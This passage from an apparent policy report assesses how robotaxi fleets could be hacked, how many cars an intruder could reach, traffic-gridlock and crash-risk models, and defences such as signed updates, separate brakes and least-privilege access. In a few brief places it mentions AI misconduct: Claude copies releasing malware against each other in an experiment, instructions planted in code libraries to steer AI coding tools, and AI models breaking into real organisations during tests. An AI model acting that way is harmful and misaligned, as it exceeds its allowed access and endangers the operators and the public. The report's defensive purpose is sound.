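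Researchers have changed the software of individual cars from a distance. In 2018 a team at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used a series of weaknesses in a Tesla Model S, including one in the software of the computer that connects its internal networks. According to Hegyi and Erdődi, the team could open the doors and apply the brakes while the car was moving. The team didn't take over the system that sends updates to all of Tesla's customers, so this isn't a precedent for altering a whole fleet. There is no publicly known case of anyone sending a harmful update to a robotaxi fleet.

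### Software development and AI-written code

An intruder who changes the driving program while engineers are still writing it does not need to forge a signature, because the operator signs the program after testing and approving it. The altered program could do as much harm as a false update and reach as many cars, but it would first have to pass the operator's review.

The school-bus fault reached most of the fleet before Waymo knew about it, which gives some idea of how well such a review catches rare problems. Waymo wasn't looking for sabotage, but nobody had tried to hide the fault, and a deliberate change could be harder to find. If the change took effect only on a chosen date, no amount of test driving before then would reveal it. Engineers could find it only by reading the code or by testing the program with the clock set forward.

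AI coding tools add to the problem. A model could mistakenly write code with a weakness that an engineer misses and an outsider later finds. An outsider could also plant instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a public code library, hoping the model will follow them. A model might also make a harmful change that nobody asked for, as the Claude copies did in Anthropic's experiment when they released malware against each other.

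Human review remains the obvious safeguard, but the overall protection is weaker if AI also does some of the checking. Suppose reviewers miss 5% of harmful changes and automated tests miss 10%. If the misses are independent, one harmful change in 200 gets through. But if the same AI model writes both the change and its tests, the tests may miss whatever is wrong with the change, because both come from the same misunderstanding or planted instruction. In the worst case the tests catch nothing, and one harmful change in 20 gets through.

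Corrupting the training data is another way to alter the program. Modern driving systems learn much of their behaviour from examples, so corrupted examples can corrupt the behaviour without any change to the code. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used this method to manipulate how driving software predicts the paths of vehicles, without detailed knowledge of how the software works. A fleet that learns from its own trips gives outsiders some chance to influence the examples, but they would need to affect many trips to make a difference, and the operator chooses which trips to use.

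There is no public example of sabotage in a robotaxi's code, whether by a person or an AI. Little public information exists about how much AI-written code the cars run. Peña's testimony describes Waymo's release process in some detail but doesn't mention AI-written code. An official should ask the operator whether AI models can change the driving program, whether a person reads every such change, and whether the tests come from a separate source.

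### Suppliers and the base vehicle

The best-known takeover of a moving car came through the base vehicle's electronics. In 2013, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed they could jerk the steering wheel of a Toyota Prius and disable the brakes of a Ford Escape, but only with laptops wired to the cars' computers (GBH, 2015). Carmakers could reply that an attacker already in the car has easier ways to cause a crash.

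Two years later, the pair hacked a car wirelessly. Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Valasek, who worked for the security firm IOActive, had spent about a year on the project, Fortune (2015) reported. Andy Greenberg, a writer for Wired, volunteered to drive a Jeep Cherokee on a highway at 70 mph while the researchers connected to it from miles away over the mobile phone network. They changed the air conditioning and then disabled the transmission while a large lorry was close by. Greenberg rolled down an exit ramp and got the car moving again by switching the ignition off and on. According to the account quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015), the researchers could also disable the brakes and, at lower speeds, kill the engine.

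They got in through Uconnect, the Jeep's internet-connected entertainment system, and moved from there to the internal network that carries commands to the engine, brakes and steering. Uconnect had more access to that network than it needed. The main defence for any connected car is to separate the parts that connect to the internet from the network that controls driving.

Fiat Chrysler first planned to contact the owners of 471,000 vehicles. Within days it had recalled about 1.4 million, as Costa-Roberts reported, because it thought they might have the weakness. That is more than 300 times the size of Waymo's fleet. The researchers had taken over one vehicle, with its driver's consent, and nobody showed that they could control the rest at once. But the recall does show how far a flaw can spread when many models share one supplier's part.

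The repair was slow because, as the security company Bitdefender pointed out, Fiat Chrysler needed someone with physical access to each vehicle to install the fix, even though researchers could rewrite the Jeep's software over the internet. A robotaxi operator can send most repairs wirelessly. But if an intruder disabled a robotaxi's transmission at 70 mph, there would be no human driver to get it off the road. The driving system would have to do that using the same electronics the intruder had just tampered with.

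#### Chinese-built vehicles

Senators also questioned Peña about Waymo's Chinese-built vehicles, Tangermann reported. In his written testimony, Peña stressed that Waymo designs and makes its driving technology in Silicon Valley and installs it in the vehicles in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo supports the federal ban on Chinese driving software.

This is a good answer to the question of who writes the driving program, but not a full one to the question about the base vehicle, whose own computers turn a braking command into pressure on the brakes. If those computers contained a hidden function, the car could do something else even when the driving system issued correct commands. An intruder would also need a way to trigger the function from a distance. An official should therefore ask which wireless parts of the base vehicle Waymo removes, replaces or disconnects in Mesa, and who has checked. Nothing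 public suggests that anyone has planted such a function.

A supplier's nationality is a clue to motive, but the harm depends more on how many cars share the part. The Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin was a 2024 Jaguar with the company's fifth-generation driving system, which most of the fleet also used at the time of the June recall. If most of the cars with that system are Jaguars, a flaw in the Jaguar's electronics would affect far more of the fleet than a flaw in the Chinese vans.

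Add-on devices can be a weak point too. Hegyi and Erdődi report that in 2015 researchers at the University of California, San Diego reached the wipers and brakes of a Corvette through a plug-in device of the kind that insurers and fleet operators use. According to Sghaier and colleagues, thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 in 2022 by attacking its internal network through a JBL speaker. The theft required physical access to one car at a time, which makes the method poorly suited to seizing a fleet, although a robotaxi depot holds many cars in one place and employs people who open them as part of their job.

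### The sensors of one car

An attacker can also make a car misbehave by deceiving its cameras, without breaking into its computers. Hegyi and Erdődi describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers put small stickers on a speed limit sign, and a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, accelerated towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone. Sghaier and colleagues report that a university team made a Tesla Model S detect nonexistent objects and miss real ones.

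Other sensors also have weaknesses. *Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers made lidar, which measures distance with laser light, register false objects or miss real ones. False or jammed GPS signals can misdirect a vehicle or immobilise it.

These experiments don't transfer directly to a robotaxi. The sticker test made a driver-assistance system misread a single sign, and a robotaxi's detailed stored map may already include the speed limit. A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare them, so an attacker may have to fool more than one in a consistent way. But comparing sensors wouldn't expose a fake police officer in a convincing uniform, because the officer would look the same to all of them.

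An attacker who deceives a car's sensors still can't command the car, let alone the fleet. The car keeps running the operator's program and does what that program requires for the scene it has detected. Stronger passwords and better encryption don't help because nobody has broken in. The remedy is a driving system that is harder to fool, and the attack ends when someone takes the deceptive sign down.

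How quickly an attack reaches the cars matters just as much. If Waymo's fleet drives about 5 million miles a week in 15 cities, it averages roughly 48,000 miles a day in each city. In a service area with 1,000 miles of streets, a Waymo would pass an average spot about 48 times a day, or once every half hour. The cars would encounter a false sign one by one, and after the first bad reaction the operator would have some time to route the others away. An intruder in the fleet servers could reach all the cars in the same minute.

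The two problems overlap because the cars share a driving program. A trick that works on one Waymo will probably work on others in similar conditions, so people could copy it on many streets. They would still need someone on each street, and every extra person makes it easier for the police to find the group. GPS interference is a partial exception, since one transmitter can affect every car within range.

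### Ranking the ways in

The ways in that reach the most cars are generally the hardest to use. The important exception is software development, which may be much easier to enter for an insider or for an AI that the operator has already connected to its systems. The table is sorted by how many cars each way in could affect, then by how much power it gives an intruder, with the highest first. The difficulty ratings are judgements based on public descriptions and apply to an outside attacker and a well-run operator unless noted otherwise.

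| Way in | Cars within reach | Most an intruder could do | Difficulty | Closest public precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-air updates | Whole fleet | Replace the driving program | Very high | Researchers altered one Tesla, 2018 |
| Software development | Whole fleet | Change the driving program with the operator's approval | Very high; moderate for an insider or a connected AI | Accidental school-bus fault, 3,067 cars |
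| Fleet servers and dispatch | Whole fleet | Misdirect or halt cars, read trip data | High | Location leak, about 800,000 Volkswagen group cars |
| Maps | One district to the whole fleet | Close or open roads | High | Accidental trapping of six Waymos, 2024 |
| Suppliers and base vehicle | Every car with the same part | Interfere with brakes, steering or motor | High; lower for the supplier | Takeover of one Jeep, 1.4 million vehicles recalled |
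| Remote assistance | Cars that ask for help | Give false answers, suggest bad paths | Moderate to high; low for a bribed agent | Mistaken answer about a school bus in Austin |
| Ride orders | One car per account; more from inside the service | Choose where cars go | Very low with ordinary accounts | 50 Waymos sent to a dead-end street |
| Sensors | Cars passing one place | Make a car misread the road | Low to high, depending on the trick | Altered speed sign, 2020 |

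## Estimating the harm

A break-in could lead to a few stolen trip records, an hour of disrupted city traffic or many deaths, depending on which safeguards in the cars still work. The table lists harms from the easiest for an intruder to cause to the hardest.

| Harm | What the intruder needs | Safeguards in the car that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading camera and trip data | A login or server that can read the data | None |
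| Stopping cars | The power to order a stop, or a way to cut the cars' connection | None if the cars park; the ability to pull over if they are to block a lane |
| Sending cars to the wrong places | Control of ride orders, dispatch or maps | None on roads where the cars may drive; elsewhere, the limits on where they go |
| Blocking ambulances or an evacuation | Control of many cars in one area at a bad moment | The ability to pull over and make way for emergency vehicles |
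| Causing collisions | Control of the driving program, the sensor readings or the base vehicle's electronics | Detection of obstacles, the choice of a safe path and any separate emergency brake |

### Surveillance

Stolen data is the hardest harm to notice because the cars go on working normally. Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026, according to state data that Hubbard reported, so stolen records for that month would cover about 1.5 million rides. Some would reveal a visit to a clinic, a divorce lawyer or a shelter, and the operator couldn't recover the copies even after fixing the vulnerability.

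The cameras also film people who never ordered a ride, even before a service opens. Colorado Politics reports that Waymo had driven more than 300,000 miles in Washington with a person behind the wheel while driverless cars were still illegal there. A source close to the Trump administration told the site that officials would not welcome Chinese-made cars "surveilling sensitive security areas and landmarks". A car's ability to refuse unsafe guidance does not stop someone from using its cameras to watch people and places.

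A fleet would still be a patchy tool for spying. If a Waymo passes an average street about once every half hour, an intruder could learn when a shop closes but couldn't follow a person around town. With 20,000 cars on the same streets, one would pass about every seven minutes.

### Why collisions take more than stopping

An intruder who cuts a robotaxi's connection or sends it a false order to park only triggers a safe stop, and a car that finds room at the kerb doesn't block traffic. To cause a collision, the intruder has to make the car keep going when something is in its way.

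In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of attack. Nine cars followed one another along a single lane at up to 10 metres a second (22 mph). The cars shared their positions and speeds wirelessly. Each one worked out a safe response to each of the three cars ahead and chose the most cautious. The researchers then attacked the fifth car. They assumed that the attacker had compromised the car's own sensors as well as the wireless link, so it could not check what it received.

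| False information or command | Result |
|---|---|
| Cars ahead appear 80 metres farther away than they are | The car speeds up and hits the one in front after 53 seconds |
| No cars appear ahead | The car speeds up and hits the one in front after 43 seconds |
| Cars ahead appear to move at a tenth of their real speed | The car behind arrives 3.87 seconds late |
| The car brakes for 10 seconds | The car behind arrives 11.43 seconds late |

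Attacks that sped the car up ended in crashes, and attacks that slowed it down caused only delays. When the researchers attacked three cars at once, there were two crashes, the first within five seconds.

The simulation probably underestimates the delays, because its cars react instantly. Human drivers react more slowly, so a fleet that braked hard for no reason would cause some rear-end crashes. But the simulated crashes depended on the assumption about the sensors. A Waymo with working sensors would detect the car in front despite any false message, so an intruder would also have to corrupt the sensor readings or the driving program. Doing that in thousands of cars would probably require access to the update channel or the software development system.

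### What the traffic models found

The physicists Vivek, Yanni and colleagues made the main estimate of what mass stopping would do to a city in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (*Physical Review E*, July 2019). They imagined that hackers had stopped a random selection of cars in place.

The first simulations used a three-lane road on which cars followed and overtook one another. After the freeze, traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs. The runs included extreme cases, even one in which every car froze, so this figure isn't the chance that a real attack would stop traffic. Whether traffic stopped depended mainly on the number of stalled cars per kilometre of lane, and the number of other cars on the road made little difference.

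The reason is geometric. Two stalled cars close a two-lane road if they are almost side by side, but if they are at least 14 metres apart along the road, another car can weave between them. For a road of length *L* with *ℓ* lanes and *ρ* stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the chance of a complete blockage is

P = 1 − [1 − ((*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*))^(*ℓ*−1)]^((*Lρ*)^*ℓ*)

where *s* is the 14-metre gap. Six stalled cars per kilometre of lane, under 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic, close a two-lane road about 60% of the time. The formula also predicted the blockages well when the researchers "froze" cars in federal recordings of real traffic.

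They then closed streets at random on a digital map of Manhattan, using the formula to set each street's chance of closing, and checked which junctions were still connected. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. At 20 per kilometre, almost every street was closed. With fewer than about 2,500 stalled cars across Manhattan, more than 95% of the street links stayed open. In one run, though, 2,500 cars happened to block over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

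Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 20% of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic in Manhattan, and that stalling 10% would keep ambulances from getting through quickly. Delaying ambulances in ordinary daytime traffic would require stalling 20% of cars.

These thresholds could be too high for a real attack. The researchers did not account for traffic backing up from closed streets into open ones, or for attackers choosing where the cars stop. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, expects cities without Manhattan's grid, such as Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles, to fare worse because drivers have fewer alternative routes.

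For robotaxis, though, the thresholds could also be too low. The simulated cars stop in the lane and stay there, whereas some robotaxis would reach the kerb and staff could move others. The formula also treats every one-lane street as closed as soon as any cars stall anywhere in the city, so it overstates the harm from a small attack.

### A calculation for the San Francisco Bay Area

Waymo's largest fleet is in the Bay Area. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars covering more than 330 square miles, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). To compare this fleet with the Manhattan results, an official would divide the number of Waymo cars by the number of vehicles on the road at rush hour. If there were 100,000 vehicles, an assumed figure that a local traffic count should replace, Waymo's share would be about 1.2%, far below the 10% that would hold up ambulances.

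The conclusion holds even if the guess is very wrong. For 1,200 cars to make up 10% of traffic, there would have to be only 12,000 vehicles on the road, or 36 per square mile.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) first reported Waymo's goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If the Bay Area kept its present share of just under a third, it would have about 6,300 of them. As a second test, the last column below spreads the cars over 1,000 miles of two-lane streets. This favours the attacker because the real service area must contain far more miles of street.

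| | Waymos | Share of 100,000 vehicles | Traffic in which they would make up 10% | Stalled cars per kilometre of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12,000 vehicles | 0.4 |
| End of 2027, same share of the fleet | 6,300 | 6.3% | 63,000 vehicles | 2.0 |
| Manhattan thresholds | | 10% to 20% | | 13 |

The estimate of 6,300 is probably too high. California has approved an area more than three times as large around San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Waymo's planned services abroad will need cars too. Other operators are unlikely to add many. Uber plans 2,000 robotaxis, which InsideEVs says will be spread over about 20 cities, an average of 100 a city.

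Fleet growth still matters because two stalled cars have to stop nearly side by side to close a two-lane road, so the chance of a blockage rises with the square of the number of cars. For a kilometre of two-lane road, the formula gives a 0.4% chance with today's fleet and 10% with 6,300 cars. That fleet would be about five times the size of today's but would block about 26 times as many such roads.

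One-lane streets are more fragile because a single car can close them. Suppose those 1,000 miles of streets contain 10,000 one-lane blocks, and every Waymo stops in the lane. Today's fleet would close at most 12% of the blocks, and a regular grid stays connected until about half are closed. A fleet of 6,300, stopping at random, would close about 47%. This is a worst case, but today's safety margin may not last as the fleet grows. An official can narrow the estimate by asking what fraction of past stops blocked a lane.

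### Cars gathered in one place

A citywide average doesn't show the effect of cars stopping close together. If the 50 cars in Riley Walz's prank had stood on half a kilometre of two-lane street, their density would have been 50 per kilometre of lane, almost four times the Manhattan threshold. An intruder who gathered a few hundred cars at a few junctions could therefore do local damage that the same cars would not do if they stopped at random.

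The queue behind the stopped cars would spread the disruption. In a separate simulation of a Manhattan-like grid, Vivek and colleagues found that traffic slowed well before the road network split into disconnected parts. The disruption would probably last until someone moved the cars, and ambulances would have to find a way round.

The Manhattan thresholds are based on a dense grid with many alternative routes, so the percentages don't apply to evacuating a town with one road out, where a handful of stalled cars could block that road. An attacker could also stall the fleet without waiting for an emergency. But a power cut or a storm can halt the cars without an attack, as happened in San Francisco, so the fleet is most likely to stall on the days when ambulances are busiest.

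### Privately owned cars

Robotaxis are a tiny fraction of internet-connected vehicles. When Vivek and colleagues wrote their paper, the United States already had more than 40 million connected vehicles, about 9,000 for every Waymo in the November recall.

The four largest carmakers in New York State each accounted for about 10% of registered vehicles. The researchers estimated that hackers who disabled all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a better than 40% chance of breaking up Manhattan's traffic, and a better than 95% chance if they disabled two makers' cars. These figures overstate the danger, because a maker's registered vehicles include old ones with no connection and its models differ in their software. But even a quarter of one maker's cars would be about 2.5% of the vehicles, roughly twice Waymo's share in the Bay Area example.

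The researchers proposed dividing the vehicles among separate networks. If each of 20 networks served 5% of a city's connected cars, breaking into one would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city.

An intruder could do more harm with one robotaxi than with one private car. A private car usually has a driver who can steer it to the roadside if the engine cuts out, and its maker has no dispatch system for sending it to an address. An empty robotaxi has no driver to intervene, and it is designed to go where the servers send it. A city worried about total gridlock should look first at the big carmakers, while one worried about a blocked district should look first at its robotaxi operators. Tesla sells cars to the public and also runs robotaxis, so officials should ask whether one update system serves both.

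### Combining harm with an unknown likelihood

Risk is usually calculated as likelihood multiplied by harm, but nobody knows how likely a fleet takeover is. Waymo has gone about six years without a known takeover. If the chance were 39% a year, a company would still get through six years without one about one time in 20, so Waymo's record rules out very little.

An official can instead work out how likely an attack must be to change a decision. Waymo estimates that 55 serious crashes have been avoided, which is equivalent to about 53 a year at the fleet's present mileage. The table shows how often a takeover would have to happen to cancel that benefit, depending on how many of the 4,488 cars it caused to crash seriously.

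| Cars that cause a serious crash | Serious crashes in one attack | Frequency that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | More than once a year |
| 10% | 449 | 12% chance a year, or once in about 8 years |
| 50% | 2,244 | 2.4% chance a year, or once in about 42 years |

If the true benefit is half of Waymo's estimate, attacks half as frequent would cancel it. Unless attacks become more likely as the fleet grows, fleet size makes little difference, because a fleet five times as large would avoid about five times as many crashes and could also cause five times as many in an attack.

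Ranges help when both numbers are uncertain. Suppose the chance of a takeover that causes collisions is between 0.01% and 1% a year, and 1% to 50% of the cars would crash. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.0045 serious crashes in an average year, and multiplying the high ends gives 22. The high result is 5,000 times the low one, so a single number between them would be misleading. But the whole range is below 53, so anyone who accepts it should conclude that the cars prevent more serious crashes than attacks would cause.

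The likelihood range is a judgement that should change with new evidence. It should rise if an outside tester gets from an office computer to an operator's update system, or if a real intruder does so at any robotaxi company. It should fall if skilled testers with inside knowledge try for months and fail. The harm range depends on how many cars an attack reaches before someone stops it, how fast they are moving and whether a separate brake still works.

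Anyone who can rewrite the driving program can also stop the cars. So someone who estimates a 1% yearly chance that an intruder could cause mass collisions should estimate at least a 1% chance that one could cause a mass stop. Lost privacy and lost time can't be converted into crashes, so an official should estimate each harm separately instead of adding them into one score.

An average is also the same whether 2,244 serious crashes happen on one day or over decades. If they all happened on one day, evenly across 15 cities, each city would have about 150, and ambulances and hospitals might not cope. City officials and insurers therefore need an estimate of the worst day as well as the average year.

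## Checking the defences before an attack

The harm from a break-in depends largely on which safeguards keep working, and an official can check many of them in advance. A practical first step is to trace a hostile command from the fleet servers to the brakes and ask at each point what would stop it. The official can then check how software updates are controlled, because whoever controls them can remove the other defences, and finally check the staff and AI tools that already have access.

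Most of the public evidence comes from the letters that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla sent Senator Markey on February 17, March 3 and March 26, 2026. He asked about remote assistance, so a company may use other defences, such as signed updates, that it didn't mention. Waymo withheld its "specific system boundaries" as confidential and told Markey that disclosure would be a national security risk. An official will probably have to offer a confidentiality agreement to get useful answers.

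### 1. The car's authority to refuse

The driving program should treat guidance from outside as a request. Motional, one of the seven companies Markey questioned, said its car won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the remote worker suggested. In Aurora's reply, Interiano wrote that neither the company's staff nor "external actors" can drive its trucks by remote control, but that is true only while a truck runs Aurora's own program.

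A car is easier to defend if it accepts only a short list of commands, each with fixed limits. Tesla's letter describes such limits on remote driving. The system caps speed at 10 mph, limits acceleration, and checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting a command. The speed cap matters a lot because a car at 10 mph has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. Tesla doesn't say whether the car or the remote worker's software enforces the cap. If only the remote software does, an intruder in Tesla's servers might be able to lift it.

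A car's ability to refuse gives much less protection against false answers, as the school bus case in Austin showed, or against orders that are harmless one at a time. A car ordered to park on a certain street can't detect that 200 others have the same order. The servers have to limit how many cars get the same order, and an intruder inside the servers might remove that limit too. This is why security experts told SecureWorld that operators should guard a system as a critical target even if it only gives the cars advice.

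An official should ask for the full list of commands the servers can send and the limits on each. Outside testers should try sending unsafe paths, false answers, and orders to many cars at once.

### 2. Separation between the internet-facing and driving computers

Some of a car's computers, such as the mobile network unit and the passenger screen, connect to the outside world, while others control the driving. A gateway between the two groups should pass only a few permitted kinds of message, so that an attacker can't get from the passenger screen to the brakes the way the Jeep hackers did.

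On a web page from about 2019, Waymo claimed that its design isolates steering and braking from outside communication and protects the driving computers and stored maps from the car's wireless connections. But the company's servers must have some route to the maps, because Waymo had changed them on every affected car by the day of the San Antonio flood, according to NHTSA. That route is safe only if the car checks what arrives through it.

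Newer designs make separation harder to judge. Sghaier and colleagues explain that carmakers used to give each function its own small computer and join them through a central gateway. Now carmakers are moving to a few regional controllers and one powerful central computer, which is exposed to the outside through the mobile network unit. This saves wiring and simplifies updates. But the passenger screen and the collision-avoidance software may end up with only software between them, so two boxes on an operator's diagram could be two programs on the same machine.

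The operator should show every connection that crosses the boundary, including maintenance ports and any modem that came with the base vehicle. Because a diagram won't show connections the engineers forgot, the operator should also have a report from outside testers who started with full control of the mobile network unit and tried to reach the brakes.

### 3. Authentication of messages inside the car

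Most cars still use an internal network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in way to check which computer sent a message, as Yousseef and colleagues point out. Any computer that can send messages on it can pose as the one that controls the brakes.

The usual remedy is to attach a short code to each message. The sender computes the code from the message, a secret key and a counter that goes up each time. The receiver does the same calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. If an intruder records a genuine "release the brakes" message and resends it later, the receiver ignores it because the counter has moved on. If the code is 24 bits long, a random guess has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. At 100 guesses a second, an intruder would need about 47 hours on average, and the car should have raised an alarm long before then.

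Checking messages takes time, though probably not much. Yousseef's team simulated identity checks on radio messages between vehicles and measured less than 0.06 seconds of extra delay. A car at 30 mph travels less than three feet in that time. Checking messages inside a car is a different problem, but those messages don't have to cross a crowded radio channel.

An official should ask whether steering, braking and acceleration messages all carry authentication codes, and whether each car has its own keys. If the whole fleet shares one key, a thief who extracts it from a single car at a depot can forge messages in all of them. The defence fails if an intruder controls the genuine sender, because a hacked driving computer will attach valid codes to bad commands. Waymo also depends on the makers of its base vehicles for this protection. None of Waymo, Tesla or Zoox told Markey whether its cars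 authenticate internal messages.

### 4. A separate emergency brake

A car can have a second, simpler system that monitors the road ahead and brakes before an impact, regardless of the main program's commands. This is the only defence that could still prevent collisions after an intruder has rewritten the main program.

Waymo's letter describes its driving system as having "redundant compute, sensors, and software". Redundancy protects against breakdowns, because one computer can take over from another. It protects against an intruder only if the intruder can't change both computers. If they get their software through the same channel and check it with the same keys, one malicious update can alter both.

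The operator should be able to say who writes the backup's software, who holds its keys and whether the main computer can switch it off. A closed-track test with a deliberately faulty main program would show whether the brake works when needed.

A fully separate brake has drawbacks. The operator can't repair it as quickly, and if it mistakes steam or a plastic bag for an obstacle, the main program can't override it, so the car may cause a rear-end crash. It also doesn't help against an attack that only stops the cars.

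### 5. Signed updates

A digital signature lets a car check where software came from. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and the car checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes even one character of the software, the check fails.

An ordinary signature is only as safe as its private key. In *Deep Dive TUF* (2018), Cappos and Kuppusamy argue that nobody can prevent every break-in, so the designer must severely limit the damage one can do. They were describing The Update Framework, a general design for software updates, and Uptane is an open standard that applies the same approach to road vehicles. None of the three robotaxi companies told Markey how it signs updates, so Uptane is useful mainly as a model to compare their answers with.

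Uptane divides the work between two stores. The Image repository holds the approved software, and the people who sign it keep their keys offline. The Director repository decides which car gets which software, and it signs those instructions automatically with keys that stay online. An update then works as follows:

1. The supplier or the operator signs a record of the new software, including its size and a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and places both in the Image repository.
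2. The car sends the Director a signed list of the software on each of its computers.
3. The Director checks the list, works out what the car should install next and signs an instruction for that car.
4. The car downloads the instruction, the signed record and the software.
5. The car checks the signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that the instruction, the record and the software all match. If anything differs, it refuses to install.

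Waymo already has the information that step 2 requires. It told NHTSA in its recall filing that it knew which software each car ran and had used this to decide which cars to recall.

Step 5 also needs a trustworthy clock. If an intruder sets a car's clock back, expired records look current and the car can miss a security fix. If the clock runs far ahead, the car rejects every update as expired. Uptane advises against using GPS as the clock, because false GPS signals are common.

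#### Why several people hold the keys

Root keys are at the top of the system and determine which other keys the cars should trust. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* gives the example of an organisation with five root keys and five people. All five people take part in the setup, which also sets how many of them must sign later changes.

Suppose that number is three, and a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any one key. If a single key were enough, the thief would have a 9.6% chance of getting at least one of the five. With three needed, the chance is

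P = 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000. The operator can also lose two keys and still sign. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. Five people who keep their keys in the same office safe have, in effect, one key.

#### If someone breaks into the signing system

| What the intruder controls | What the intruder can do | What still protects the cars |
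|---|---|---|
| The connection between cars and servers | Delay or block updates | The cars reject altered or expired files |
| The Director's online keys | Send cars the wrong approved software | Computers that make the full check reject anything the Image repository's signers did not approve |
| The Image repository's signing keys | Approve malicious software | The Director must also choose it, though it may do so automatically |
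| Both sets of keys | Install malicious software on any car | Only defences outside the update system |
| Enough root keys | Replace all the other keys | Only defences outside the update system |

The second row has an exception for some small computers in a car that are too slow for all the checks. Uptane allows them to check only the Director's signature, so an intruder with the Director's key and a way to send messages inside the car could install anything on them. These computers also have no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key, whereas those that make the full check can use the root keys to identify which signatures to reject. An official should ask which computers make only the partial check, and whether any of them control the brakes or steering.

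Uptane's demonstration code includes attacks that use a stolen Director key, replayed old files and a break-in at both repositories. An operator could run the same attacks on a copy of its own system while the assessor watches.

#### Going back to an older version

Rollback returns the cars to earlier software after a bad release. An attacker could also use it to bring back mistakes that the operator has since corrected. For example, an intruder could bring back the school-bus fault by reinstalling Waymo's August 2025 release, without writing any code.

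Uptane's *Exceptional Operations* describes a release counter, a number attached to each software version. A car's computers reject any version with a lower number than the one they already have. The guide warns operators not to leave the counter unchanged between versions, because an intruder with the Director's key could then install obsolete ones. To return to older software, an operator must therefore give it a higher number and sign it again. This requires people with offline keys, so the assessor should ask how long it takes outside working hours.

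### 6. Staged release

An operator can send an update to a few cars and watch them before sending it to more. Waymo took about seven weeks to send out its hand-signal fix, according to AutoSpies. That pace suggests that Waymo releases some updates gradually, but the company has not said publicly what it checks between stages.

Suppose an intruder gets a malicious update through Waymo's signing process, and 10% of the cars that run it cause a serious crash within an hour. The operator then notices and stops the cars.

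| | Sent to 1% of the fleet | Sent to every car |
|---|---|---|
| Cars running the update | 45 | 4,488 |
| Serious crashes in the hour | 4 or 5 | 449 |
| Serious crashes if a separate brake prevents 80% | about 1 | 90 |
| Cars affected in the Bay Area | about 12 | about 1,200 |

The staged release prevents 99% of the harm, but only because the attack is obvious. If the update made one car in 1,000 crash each hour, the 45 cars would have a 4% chance of a crash in the first hour. The operator would probably see nothing wrong and send the update to the whole fleet, which would then have four or five serious crashes every hour. Keeping the update on the 45 cars for a full day would raise the chance of seeing a crash to 66%. Code set to wait for a later date would pass both the one-hour and the full-day trial.

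An intruder might skip the stages. In Uptane, the Director decides which cars get which software, so whoever holds its keys could send an approved but half-tested version to the whole fleet. An operator can make this harder by programming the cars to wait, say, 48 hours before installing a new release unless several people have signed it as urgent. The exception is necessary because Waymo sometimes has to change every car within a day, as it did after the flood.

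### 7. Staff, AI tools and outside tests

All these technical checks can fail if someone with authorised access approves the wrong thing. The usual rule for limiting access is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its job requires.

Waymo's remote assistants can use only the tools they have trained for, and they can't reach the system that enforces this limit. Motional's remote workers can see through the cameras outside the car but not those in the cabin. AI agents need limits at least as strict. An agent that writes driving software should have its own account, and it doesn't need access to the signing keys or the live fleet servers. Uptane's rule for the Director's automated processes is a good model for AI agents too. These processes may read any record and add new ones, but they should not change or delete old ones. An agent under that rule could still make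 mistakes, but it couldn't delete the records of them.

Releasing software or sending an order to the whole fleet should require approval from two people, and an AI model should not count as one of them. At Waymo, three executives approve each release. The assessor should find out whether the signing system enforces their decisions, or whether one engineer can sign software that they never saw.

**Logging.** Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all told Markey that they record what their remote staff do, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Sampling can miss a careful insider. If supervisors review 2% of sessions and a bribed agent gives 20 false answers, they have only a 33% chance of reviewing any of them. The operator should also log code changes, signatures and fleet-wide orders, and store all the records where the people and programs being monitored can't edit them.

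**Review of AI-written code.** A rule that a person must read every change an AI model writes can fail if there are too many changes to read carefully. If ten reviewers receive 500 changes a day, each change gets less than ten minutes. An assessor can test the reviewers by having someone insert harmless faults and counting how many they find. The test needs to be large, because reviewers who miss 14% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of finding all the faults in a test of 20.

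Reading the code won't reveal a change someone makes later, while the program is being built from it. Building the same code on two separate machines and comparing the results would expose a change made on only one.

**Outside penetration tests.** In a penetration test, the operator pays outsiders to try to break into its systems. A test that covers only the public website reveals almost nothing about the cars. The most useful tests start with inside access, such as a stolen staff login, a remote assistance workstation or an AI coding agent's account. The testers' report should state what access they started with, how long they had and which problems the operator has not yet fixed. If the testers use AI agents, someone should first confirm that the test network has no connection to the internet. In 2026, several AI companies' models broke into real organisations because nobody had checked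 this.

### What Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have published

The statements below come from the three letters to Markey unless the table gives another source.

| Defence | Waymo, February 17, 2026 | Tesla, March 26, 2026 | Zoox, March 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
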